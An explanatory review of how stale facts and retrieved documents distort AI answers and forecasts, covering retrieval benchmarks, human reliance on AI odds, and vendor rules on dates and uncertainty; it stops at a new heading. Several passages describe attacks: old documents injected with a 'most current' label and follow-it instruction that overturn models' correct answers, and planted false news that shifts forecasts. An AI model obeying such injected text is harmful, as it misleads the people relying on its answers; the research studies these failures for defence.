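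When old and current versions of a fact are stored together, a search can rank an outdated one first about half the time. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) took 892 facts that had changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the cycling team of Peter Sagan, who moved from Bora-Hansgrohe to TotalEnergies. Murshed stored every version and asked for the current one. On the 468 facts kept for testing, similarity search put an outdated version first 53% of the time and the current one 46% of the time. Ranking by matching words did worse, putting an outdated version first 59% of the time.

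Sorting the two best matches by date, newest first, raised the share of searches with the current version on top to 93%. Murshed then gave the top five results to two language models and checked their answers.

| How the system ranked and kept facts | Current version first | Qwen2.5-14B correct | GLM-4.6 correct | Both models correct, with years shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By similarity | 46% | 56% | 61% | 96%, 96% |
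| By similarity, newer of the top two first | 93% | 33% | 68% | 96%, 94% |
| By name and date, old versions kept | 99% | 33% | 68% | 98%, 96% |
| By name and date, old versions deleted | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98%, 97% |

The two methods that ranked by name and date returned the same first result for all 468 questions, so the 65-point gap in Qwen's accuracy comes entirely from the old versions further down the list. Without years, nothing in the results showed which of two contradictory statements was current. Sorting the results by date made Qwen's answers worse and reversing that order made them better, so it may have favoured whichever statement came last. When each statement included its year, both models picked the right one almost every time.

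Commercial web search engines rank pages by more than similarity, so the 53% isn't an estimate of how often they put an old page first. The statements in StaleBench were also unusually tidy, since each had a correct year and every sentence used a full name. When later statements used short forms such as "Ebrard" for the politician Marcelo Ebrard, as news articles do, sorting by date put the current version first only 74% of the time.

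Deleting outdated facts works well if the system can recognise them. Yadav's product, MemStrata, closes an old entry when a new statement gives a different value for the same property of the same thing. When it had to answer, a small model gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases with ordinary similarity search and in 0% to 3% with MemStrata. Yadav designed both the product and the tests, and the test sentences followed fixed patterns that suit MemStrata's rule for closing entries.

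This rule would help with only some of the evidence for a forecast. A report that Candidate A has withdrawn replaces every earlier report that the candidate is running, but a new poll doesn't replace another from the same week, because both are imperfect measurements of the same opinion and the best estimate uses both. MemStrata also relies on facts arriving in the order they became true, and a web search can easily return July's article after September's.

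A system may also record that a fact has expired but not use that record when it searches. Murshed tested Graphiti, a memory system, on 150 facts. It correctly marked most outdated entries as it stored new ones, but its default search didn't use the marks, and the current version of a fact came first in 35% of searches. That rose to 83% when Murshed made the search use the marks.

### When an old document overturns a right answer

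A model may retrieve a document and its date but still fail to detect that the document no longer applies. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 questions whose correct answer had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. For example, the US Supreme Court overruled its *Chevron* decision in 2024, ending four decades of courts deferring to federal agencies.

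The researchers first asked each question without any document and kept those a model answered correctly. They then asked again with one added line giving the old recommendation and its year. In a stronger version, they labelled this line "most current" and told the model to follow it wherever it conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. The table shows how often two small models changed from a right answer to a wrong one, on 37 to 60 questions per subject.

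| Subject | Llama-3.1-8B, plain line | Llama-3.1-8B, told to follow it | Qwen2.5-7B, plain line | Qwen2.5-7B, told to follow it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 30% | 66% | 36% | 76% |
| Law | 17% | 20% | 44% | 62% |
| Software | 16% | 29% | 29% | 35% |
| Platform policy | 15% | 42% | 41% | 54% |

In a separate comparison on medical questions, which used a neutral label throughout, the instruction alone raised the rate from 30% to 66% for Llama and from 37% to 75% for Qwen. The false "most current" label therefore wasn't the main cause of the higher rates.

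A model that follows an old document because the prompt tells it to is partly just following instructions. The plain line, at 15% to 44%, is closer to a real web search, but it's still artificial because a real page would contain more text and the search would usually return other pages too.

Larger models were no safer when told to follow the document. In medicine, the rates were 91% for Llama-3.1-70B and 85% for Qwen2.5-72B. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly on its own in every subject, but one old document overturned 74 of its 83 right answers in medicine and 12 of 46 in law. This test appears to have included the instruction too. Current recommendations corrected 97% to 100% of the medical answers that models had got wrong. The models seem to follow the document they receive, whether it is old or new.

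To test whether models use dates at all, Ahmed and colleagues chose 50 of the reversals for which official sources showed when the old recommendation stopped applying. They gave models the same old document and the same question twice, changing only the stated date of the question. The old answer was still right on the earlier date but wrong on the later one, so the model should have changed its answer.

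| Information in the prompt | Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly | Llama-3.1-70B switched correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates only | 6 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| End of validity stated in a sentence | 50 of 50 | 47 of 50 |
| End of validity stated in a table | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |

The difference is large, but the two tasks aren't equally hard. A model only has to compare two dates if the prompt says when the recommendation stopped being valid. If the prompt gives dates without saying this, the model has to remember that the recommendation changed, which it can't do if its training data didn't cover the change. The 6 and 7 therefore reflect both missing knowledge and a failure to use knowledge the model has. This distinction hardly matters for live forecasting, because a chatbot that searches for news is usually looking for things it doesn't know.

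The two smaller models improved much less when the prompt stated the end of validity. In the larger models, the researchers also copied the internal values for the question's date from one version of the prompt into the other. The models' preferences changed with the copied values, which is good evidence that the date caused the switch.

A model can recognise that a document is outdated and still follow it. When the researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B to classify the medical documents, it labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, along with 39 of the 87 current ones. When a separate prompt told it to follow the document, it gave wrong or unclear answers to 35 of 53 questions it had previously got right, although it had labelled all 53 documents as superseded.

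In a test by Ahmed and colleagues, filtering the documents before the model saw them helped only modestly. Their rule ranked documents by similarity and recency, weighted equally, with a small bonus for wording that marks a replacement. Each question had one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, the rule reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, but more than half were still overturned. For GPT-4o on legal questions, the share fell from 70% to 61%. Without dates, results ranged from an improvement of 4 points to a worsening of about 1. With wrong dates, the rule never selected the current document.

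### From outdated facts to outdated odds

These experiments on ranking and old documents all tested facts rather than probabilities. It's reasonable to infer that old pages distort a chatbot's forecasts in the same way, because a forecast usually starts from facts such as who is running and what the latest polls found. But forecasts should treat old evidence differently. A recommendation that doctors have withdrawn should count for nothing, while a July poll is still some evidence about a November election.

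How much it should count depends on how fast opinion moves. Suppose each poll of Candidate A's lead has an independent error of 3 points and opinion drifts by a standard deviation of 0.4 points a day, the rate in the earlier example of a nowcast. A poll from today has a variance of 3² = 9. After 70 days, the drift adds 70 × 0.4² = 11.2, so the July poll has a variance of 20.2 as a guide to opinion today. The best average weights each poll by one divided by its variance:

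share of the July poll = (1/20.2) / (1/20.2 + 1/9) ≈ 0.31

If Candidate A led by 6 points in July and is tied in a poll from 20 September, the best estimate of the lead is about 1.8 points. With 44 days left for the lead to drift, A's chance of winning is about 69%. A model that treated both polls as current would estimate a 3-point lead and give 81%, while one that ignored the July poll would give 50%. Giving an old page too much or too little weight can therefore distort a forecast, so a date filter that discards the page doesn't solve the problem.

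### How more news can make a forecast worse

Even current news can make forecasts less accurate. Lu and Zhang gave small models 500 resolved questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites, with and without articles crawled in the 60 days before each forecast. The articles worsened the Brier score of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.159 to 0.250, and that of the Llama-based Hermes-3 from 0.192 to 0.226. Always answering 15%, the share of events that happened, would have scored 0.127, and market prices scored 0.074.

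The news made both models slightly better at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't, but it also raised nearly all their forecasts. Qwen's average forecast rose from 33% to 49%. Forecasts also rose with the number of articles, averaging 20% with none and 46% with three to five.

One likely reason is that reporters write about a possible ban or resignation but rarely about days when nothing happens. Several articles may also repeat a single rumour. Lu and Zhang lowered Qwen's score to 0.222 by having the model make a separate forecast from each article and taking the median. A prompt that stressed base rates, together with a stricter choice of articles, lowered it to 0.184. Both scores were still worse than the score without news.

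Lu and Zhang were mainly interested in deliberately planted false stories. A few of these could shift the forecasts a long way, and it made no difference whether the articles were attributed to a major news agency or an obscure site. The models apparently treated almost any text on the topic as strong evidence.

With larger models, the effect of news depends on the subject. Karkar and Chopra gave four models 150 questions from the first seven months of 2025, both without news extracts and with up to ten from before each question opened. The table shows how many they got right.

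| Subject (25 questions each) | Average of four models, without → with news | GPT-5 alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finance | 47% → 59% | 56% → 60% |
| Sports | 52% → 59% | 52% → 56% |
| Politics | 67% → 68% | 64% → 72% |
| Geopolitics | 85% → 80% | 84% → 84% |
| Technology | 68% → 58% | 68% → 68% |
| Entertainment | 63% → 49% | 52% → 56% |

Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but these are hard to trust. Without news, GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitical questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. If each probability had been on the same side of 50% as its answer, the score would have been at most 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Some of the model's numbers were probably its confidence in "No," which the scoring treated as the probability of "Yes."

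Their examples show several ways news can mislead a model. Asked whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, a model correctly answered "No" on its own, but changed to "Yes" after reading headlines from April and May that called such a rise likely. On another question, a model had correctly expected applications for MATS, a recurring academic programme, to open in March. The search returned pages about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model confused the two and changed to a wrong answer.

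A third example is less convincing. After reading about record highs, a model raised its probability that the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June from 34% to 54%. The index fell short, but a single outcome can't show that 54% was unreasonable.

GPT-5 didn't lose accuracy in any subject and went from 94 to 99 right answers out of 150. Each of the other three models got three to six fewer right. Differences this small could be chance, though they fit the idea that stronger models make better use of news. Newer models may do better, but in Prophet Arena, models fell behind the market just before resolution even when they had fresh articles and current prices.

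## How people use the odds an AI gives them

Suppose the colleague who opens the donor's memo on 12 October thinks Candidate A has an even chance, then reads the AI's 62% and settles on 60%. Whether that was sensible depends on how accurate the AI's forecast is. Over-reliance means following an AI's output more than its accuracy warrants, and under-reliance means following it less. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) emphasises that over-reliance is a behaviour, distinct from trust, which is a state of mind. A person who distrusts a chatbot may still copy its answer to save time.

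If a question has a known answer, researchers can count how often people follow the AI when it's wrong and how often they reject it when it's right. They need both counts because people can avoid the first error by always ignoring the AI and the second by always copying it.

People can also lose accuracy by relying on an AI too little. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 27 people visual puzzles and told them that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. The participants solved 37% of the puzzles alone and 50% after seeing the AI's answers, and they would probably have done much better by copying every answer.

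Odds are harder to judge this way, because a 62% chance can't be wrong by itself. Researchers can instead measure how far people move towards the advice:

weight on the AI = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The colleague moved 10 of the 12 points from 50% to 62%, a weight of 0.83. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the best weight is

colleague's error² / (colleague's error² + AI's error²)

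Suppose the colleague's estimates are typically 15 points away from the probability that current evidence supports, and the AI's fresh estimates are typically 10 points away. The best weight on a fresh AI estimate is then 225/325, or 0.69. If the probability has typically moved 20 points since the AI's information date, the AI's squared error rises from 100 to 500, and the best weight falls to 0.31.

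| AI estimate | Weight on it | Typical error of the combined estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ignored | 0 | 15 points |
| Fresh | 0.69 | 8 points |
| Stale, but weighted as if fresh | 0.69 | 16 points |
| Stale, and weighted for its age | 0.31 | 12 points |

With these figures, a reader who mistakes an old estimate for a current one does slightly worse than a reader with no AI. How much a reader should rely on the estimate therefore depends on its date, which the memo doesn't give.

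### What hedging does

In *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested how people respond when an AI expresses doubt. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers based on those of Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but…").

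| Group | Correct when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong | Correct overall | Searched the internet themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 78% | 65% | 74% | 93% |
| AI, no hedges | 89% | 33% | 64% | 19% |
| AI, first-person hedges | 90% | 48% | 73% | 27% |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 89% | 40% | 68% | 23% |

First-person hedges raised overall accuracy from 64% to 73%. The gain came from the questions the AI got wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on those. The effect of impersonal hedges was smaller and could be due to chance.

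The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Seeing hedges seems to have made people more careful in general. When the AI was wrong, the first-person group answered 52% of the hedged questions and 44% of the unhedged ones correctly, compared with 33% in the group that saw no hedges. These hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, which could discourage a company from adding them.

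The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, which is much worse than a current chatbot, so the experiment exaggerates the harm of having one. The last column of the table is probably more relevant to live events. Nearly everyone without an AI answer searched the internet, while fewer than one in five did so after seeing an unhedged answer, though some people in the AI groups did read the pages it linked to. Skipping the search may do little harm when the question is about a medical fact, but a search about Candidate A might have shown that the candidate had withdrawn.

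The exact wording matters as well. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) lists how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases.

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

Every percentage in the list is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. The gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" would then be only four people, but the gap between phrases that express doubt and those that express confidence is far too large to be due to chance. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models' stated confidence exceeds their accuracy on average, particularly on hard tasks.

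### What people take from a percentage

People also respond to uninformative numbers. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to assess eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, they saw an AI's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents they could open. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

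People used 63% of the verdicts with a certainty above 50% and 47% of those below. The AI was right equally often in both groups, so the 16-point difference was a response to a number with no useful information. People did somewhat better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, using 73% of the right ones and 36% of the wrong ones.

They probably managed this by reading the evidence. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, whereas people in Kim and colleagues' experiment clicked a link for only about a third of the answers. Warren and colleagues put the documents in the same window as the verdict. They also made checking the AI the purpose of the task, so a busy colleague reading a memo would probably check less.

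Some participants judged the documents by whether they contained statistics. One said that "actual numbers and data from respectable sources" usually settled the matter, although the documents didn't name their sources. A precise probability such as 62% might seem more credible for the same reason, even if the evidence behind it is old.

A model's internal probabilities often distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones better than its readers can. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 301 people, using GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o. Participants read the models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities for their answers.

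In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's internal probability was higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time. People's estimates were higher for the right answer only about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then had the models write explanations that sounded unsure, somewhat sure or sure. When they kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal probability, people's estimates of whether the AI was right improved noticeably. But people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve; they could tell that the AI was probably wrong without knowing which answer was right.

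This remedy wouldn't help much with stale facts. A model's internal probability comes from its training data, so a model that named the candidates with high confidence in January would name the same ones just as confidently in October.

### Whether better probabilities help

Making an AI's probabilities more accurate doesn't always teach people to make better ones. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 beginners judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time, then took a test without it. During practice, one group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw well-calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only "cancer" or "not cancer".

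Only the group that had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The miscalibration part of its Brier score fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while that part barely changed for the other two groups. Accuracy rose by three or four points in all three groups. People seem to have learned from the cautious AI to avoid extreme probabilities, which they had overused at the start.

The test measured what people had learned once the AI was gone, not how well they used its advice, so it doesn't show that chatbots should understate their confidence. The problem with the well-calibrated version was also specific to an AI that is nearly always right. Most elections and ceasefires are much harder to predict than these cell images were for the AI, so well-calibrated odds on them would already include many middling numbers like 62%.

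Explanations can help or hurt, depending on the task. In two larger experiments, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 people visual puzzles and 80 people logic questions from the US law school admission test. They split the participants into groups of 20 and gave each group a different kind of support. The AI was right on six questions out of ten.

| Task and support | Agreed with AI when it was right | Corrected AI when it was wrong | Correct overall |
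| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Puzzles, AI answer and AI explanation | 84% | 16% | 57% |
| Puzzles, AI answer and probabilities | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| Logic, AI answer only | 63% | 28% | 49% |
| Logic, AI answer and AI explanation | 89% | 48% | 73% |
| Logic, AI answer and expert's explanation | 68% | 36% | 56% |
| Logic, AI answer and probabilities | 55% | 35% | 47% |

The differences between kinds of support on the puzzles could be due to chance. People without AI solved only a quarter of the puzzles, so those who failed to correct the AI often did so because the puzzle was too hard. On the logic questions, AI explanations were clearly the best support, and people who had them did better than the AI alone.

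A reader can check a logical argument using only the question and the explanation, but a forecast also depends on current facts. The reader can check whether a four-point lead fits odds of 62%, but can't tell from the explanation whether the lead still exists. A well-written explanation based on July's polls might therefore increase reliance on outdated odds. *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models*, an experiment with 308 people, found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources reduced reliance on wrong ones.

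A track record may be more useful than an explanation. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) asked 272 people to judge whether individuals earned more than $80,000 a year. Most had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw the AI's confidence in each prediction, and others saw how accurate it had been for similar individuals. Both kinds of information helped people judge when to trust the AI. For a forecast, the equivalent of accuracy for similar individuals would be the model's past accuracy on the same kind of event when its evidence was equally old.

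### Learning from mistakes

Users might learn from experience how reliable a chatbot's odds are. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of learning with an AI tool that draws diagrams. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five mistakes. They could then bid to use it on a new diagram, which earned them 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

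| Mistakes out of ten | Average bid | Value of the chance at that success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column assumes that the tool would succeed as often for the participants as it had in the demonstration. The true value may have been lower, because the participants wrote their own instructions for the tool. The bids fell by only 6 cents while the value in that column fell by 20, so people learned from the mistakes, but not nearly enough. Mistakes on easy diagrams didn't reduce the bids significantly more than mistakes on hard ones.

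These participants could see at once whether a diagram was wrong, but judging a chatbot's odds takes a record of many forecasts, which most users won't keep. Even specialists have trouble judging forecasts of presidential elections. *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) quotes a paper in which the political scientists Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Sean Westwood argue that these elections are too rare for anyone to tell from the results which forecasters are skilled.

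### When the AI makes a prediction

Fewer experiments involve forecasts. In one published in 2024, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues gave 991 people six forecasting questions. Some people could consult a version of GPT-4 instructed to reason like a superforecaster, and others could consult a version instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates. Both versions made people's forecasts roughly a quarter more accurate than those of a control group, which had a weaker model that gave no forecasts.

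The benefit is encouraging, but it's worrying that an assistant designed to forecast badly helped too. The background information in its answers may have been useful even if its odds weren't, so the experiment doesn't show that people can spot bad odds. The experiment used only six questions, so the results depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

A prediction can also change what people do. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) ran four studies with 1,305 people, based on Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A contained $1, and Box B contained either $3 or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told participants in the AI groups that an AI had already predicted their choice, and had put the $3 in Box B only if it predicted they would leave Box A.

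The contents of the boxes were already fixed, so taking both always paid $1 more than taking Box B alone. In the first study, 41% of people in the AI group took only Box B, compared with 26% of those told that a random wheel had filled it. In the second study, 42% to 45% did so with an AI and 15% with a random process. No AI had predicted anything in either study, but mentioning an AI prediction multiplied the odds of giving up the sure dollar by 3.39 across the two.

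The effect also persisted when earlier predictions had failed. After five rounds in which the supposed AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, 31% still took only Box B. Human experts had at least as much influence. In a study using everyday scenarios, such as a job interview, people made the equivalent choice 37% of the time after an expert's prediction, 27% after an AI's and 11% with no prediction.

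These predictions were about the participants' own choices in the experiment, none of which could affect a public event. Election odds are partly a prediction of what voters will do, including voters who read the odds. The dispute over whether the odds change those voters' behaviour began with human forecasters.

### Win probabilities and turnout

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) argue that published win probabilities make elections look less competitive than they are and can discourage people from voting. In a survey experiment with 4,151 people, they presented essentially the same forecast of a race either as a chance of winning or as an expected share of the vote with a margin of error. People who saw the chance of winning were more certain that the leader would win. About one in ten confused the chance of winning with a vote share.

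A reader who mistakes Candidate A's 62% chance of winning for a share of the vote would greatly overestimate A's lead. If the forecast of A's vote share has a standard error of 2 points, a 62% chance of winning a two-candidate race corresponds to an expected share of about 50.6%. That is nearly a tie, while 62% of the vote would be a landslide. With the same standard error, an expected share of 52% gives an 84% chance of winning.

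To test how forecasts affect turnout, Westwood and colleagues used a game that simulated elections and made voting costly. People voted less as the published odds moved away from 50%, while forecasts of vote share had no detectable effect. In US election surveys since 1952, people who expected one candidate to win "by quite a bit" were also less likely to vote. This is a correlation, and such people may differ from others in ways the surveys don't measure.

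The argument over the paper started before it reached a journal. Gelman reviewed that argument in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). Nate Silver said people in the experiment were underconfident, not overconfident, when they saw win probabilities. One commenter suggested that both sides could be right, because people may mentally lower a 75% chance to 65% and still expect a landslide.

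Oleg Urminsky, who had studied the same question with Lucy Shen, objected to the claim about turnout. Their experiments confirmed that win probabilities produce more extreme beliefs than margins do. In one study of 1,163 people, those who saw Hillary Clinton's chance of winning thought the forecast gave her 60.5% of the vote, when it gave her 52.6%. But across four studies with 854 people, the format had no significant effect on whether people intended to vote (p = 0.13).

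Urminsky added that margins mislead people too, by making the leader's chances seem lower than they are. He also argued that the distortion is smallest in close races, where a few missing votes matter most. Westwood's team replied that they had used a game in which voting had a cost because 93% of people in their own survey said they would vote, which left little room to detect an effect.

The effect on beliefs is well supported, since two teams found it independently. The evidence for an effect on turnout comes mostly from the game, and real voters have many other reasons to vote. Gelman doubted that forecasts have large effects on behaviour but didn't rule out that they could decide a close election.

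Nobody in this debate was studying chatbots or old forecasts, but if odds do affect turnout, outdated odds could affect it even after the race has changed. Suppose Candidate A's chance was 90% in January and is 50% in October. A supporter who reads the January figure in October might not vote, even though the race is now a toss-up.

### Whether people notice dates

Outdated claims can do harm before anyone checks their date. On 8 September 2008, shares in United Airlines' parent company fell from about $12 to $3 within minutes. A 2002 story about United's bankruptcy, which had ended in 2006, had resurfaced on a newspaper's website without its original date. Google's news service picked it up, and a summary then reached investors through Bloomberg terminals. Nasdaq halted trading, and the shares recovered to about $11 by the close, 11% below their previous price.

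The story had been accurate when it was written, but the information about its date was faulty, and investors with money at stake sold before checking. A single episode can't show how often people make this mistake, and some of the selling may have been automatic.

Westwood and colleagues describe a similar case from the night of the 2018 US midterm elections, when FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts in its live forecast and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House. Republicans' odds on PredictIt, a betting market, also rose above 50%, and US government bond yields rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. FiveThirtyEight soon changed its method. Both markets may have been reacting to the same early vote counts, so the forecast wasn't necessarily the cause. If it was, traders acted on odds that lasted only a short time.

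In 2020, Facebook began warning users who were about to share a news article more than 90 days old. A fixed limit like this would work badly for odds. In the earlier ceasefire example, a 40% forecast was wrong by 24 points after 20 days, while a forecast for an event several years away might hardly change in 90 days.

None of the experiments above varied the age of the AI's evidence, so they don't show whether a date would make people rely less on an old probability. They did find that people search less when they have an answer in front of them, and that people respond to how confident the wording is even when that confidence is uninformative. Both findings probably apply to live events too, since neither seems specific to medical questions or fact-checking.

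The size of these effects is less likely to carry over to forecasts of unfolding events. People answering trivia or medical questions usually have less relevant information than the AI, but someone following an election may have seen last night's debate, which the model has no information about, and might rightly ignore its odds. That person may also accept or reject the odds because they want one candidate to win. The risk of over-reliance is probably greatest for events the reader doesn't follow, such as a distant war, because the reader knows nothing that would conflict with the old figure.

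Researchers could test date labels by showing people the same 62% with no date, with "based on evidence up to 31 January", or with the date and how much the probability is likely to have moved since. They would measure how much weight those people gave the number and whether they searched for news. If labels work as they should, people would give less weight to old odds on a fast-moving event than they would without a label, but the same weight to odds that are recent or rarely change. If people gave less weight to every dated number, the label would only be acting as a hedge.

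## What an answer should say about its date and likely change

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish instructions on how their chatbots should handle old information. Anthropic's are in the system prompts for its Claude apps. *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated 1 September, puts the end of the model's reliable knowledge at the end of June 2026. Claude should answer as a well-informed person from June would if talking to someone today. On current events, it should give its latest information, mention that this may be outdated and point the user to web search. It should say so if it gives a specific figure it can't verify, and admit that it doesn't know if it has no real basis for one.

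Suppose the donor asks about Candidate A with search switched off, and Claude replies, "62%, but I can't verify this and it may be outdated. Try a web search." This would roughly follow the instructions, but the donor wouldn't know whether the evidence was three weeks or three months old. Claude should mention its cutoff only when it's relevant, as it clearly is here, but the prompt leaves that judgement to Claude and doesn't ask it to estimate how much a figure may have changed.

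Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes a version of another model's prompt dated 9 November. That version gives a cutoff of the end of May and has nearly the same rules, but not the one about unverified figures. It also includes a request for brief caveats and a ban on stock phrases such as "worth noting".

These rules apply only in Anthropic's own apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the apps' prompt also includes the current date, and updates to the prompt don't apply to the API, which other companies use to build products on Claude. A broker or news site that builds a chatbot through the API has to supply the date and the rules itself.

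### Dated notices

Anthropic also uses the prompt to tell Claude about a few events after its cutoff. In the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic explains that it suspended access to two models on 12 June 2026 to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July. It tells Claude to confirm this if asked, bear in mind that things may have changed since, and search for newer information if it can. The software developer Simon Willison, who quoted the notice on his blog, thought it was meant to prevent wrong answers about the export controls.

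Anthropic had already included this notice in July, and it was still accurate in November because every event in it has a date. Another note in the November prompt gives no date for the practice of passing some questions from Fable to Opus. It calls the practice "very recent!", but the announcement it quotes describes the practice as part of Fable 5's launch, five months earlier.

A developer could use dated notices for forecasts too, for example to tell a model that a candidate withdrew on 1 September. But someone has to write each notice, so the notices can cover only a few events that many users ask about.

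### OpenAI's rules on uncertainty

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, lists outdated information and predictions among the causes of uncertainty (OpenAI, 2025). It instructs models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, and to do so more explicitly when the stakes are high.

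In one example in the Spec, a question about the population of Paraguay, the approved answer comes from a web search and starts with "As of January 8, 2025". The rejected answer presents a figure from the 2022 census as the current population. Another approved answer, about a company takeover, includes the phrase "As of now, there has been no official confirmation". A model answering from memory couldn't know whether that was still true, and if someone copies the answer into a memo, readers can't tell what date "now" refers to.

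The same version told models to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asked for them, and to use phrases such as "I think" or "If my information is up to date" instead. This was a guideline, the kind of rule that context can override most easily. A user who asks for "the odds" has arguably asked for a percentage, so a model could answer "62%". It could give the same forecast as "I think so" to a user who asks "Will Candidate A win?", which isn't a request for a percentage.

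OpenAI's advice to prefer words over percentages may no longer apply. Its *Model Release Notes* describe a revision of the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 that added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a larger revision on 29 October, which reorganised the document around five values. One of these, honesty and transparency, includes being truthful about what a model is uncertain of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI dropped most of its style rules, which could have included the advice on percentages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice, so the general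 duty to express uncertainty has probably survived.

The October 2025 version also ranked answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. The ranking makes sense for factual questions but works badly for forecasts. Suppose these answers earn 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, in that order. If Candidate A has a 62% chance, a confident "A will win" earns 0.62 × 4 = 2.48 points on average, while a hedged "A will probably win" earns 0.62 × 3 + 0.38 × 1 = 2.24. With evenly spaced points, the confident answer scores better whenever the chance is above 50%. OpenAI doesn't assign points, and a heavier penalty for confident errors would change the result. Still, a ranking like this can't replace a proper scoring rule, which rewards a model for stating the actual 62%.

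### Numbers, words and ranges

People understand words for probability very differently. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". When Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, asked his colleagues what odds they'd had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The argument for using words anyway is that a figure like 62% can look more precise than the evidence behind it, and in an election forecast some readers mistake it for a share of the vote.

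US intelligence agencies use a standard scale on which "likely" means 55% to 80%. The scale helps readers who know it, but it can hide large revisions. Candidate A's probability could rise from 57% to 78% and still be described as "likely".

Misreading a probability word can add as much error as relying on a stale forecast. If an answer uses "likely" for a 62% probability and the reader takes it to mean 80%, the reader's expected Brier score rises by 0.18², or about 0.032. Rounding 62% to "about 60%" adds only 0.0004, so a rounded number is usually the best choice when someone wants odds. Very small and very large probabilities need more care, because rounding 1% up to 5% makes an event look five times as likely.

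A range such as "55% to 70%" could mean that experts disagree, that the model gets different answers when it tries again, or that the odds will probably stay within those limits until the election. For a single bet on the outcome, only the average matters. Someone who thinks 55% and 69% are equally likely to be the right figure should bet as if it were 62%.

A range better shows how much the odds may change. If the lead drifts at random and polling errors are as large as assumed earlier, a 62% forecast made on 20 September has an 80% chance of being between 37% and 84% if updated on 12 October, when the colleague opens the memo. Under the same assumptions, a 62% forecast made on 31 January could be anywhere between 9% and 99% if updated on 20 September. Real races probably vary less, since many voters never change sides, but January's figure would still be a poor guide to the odds in September.

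A model should therefore give one number for the present and, if the event is volatile, a separate range for a later date.

### Which claims need a date

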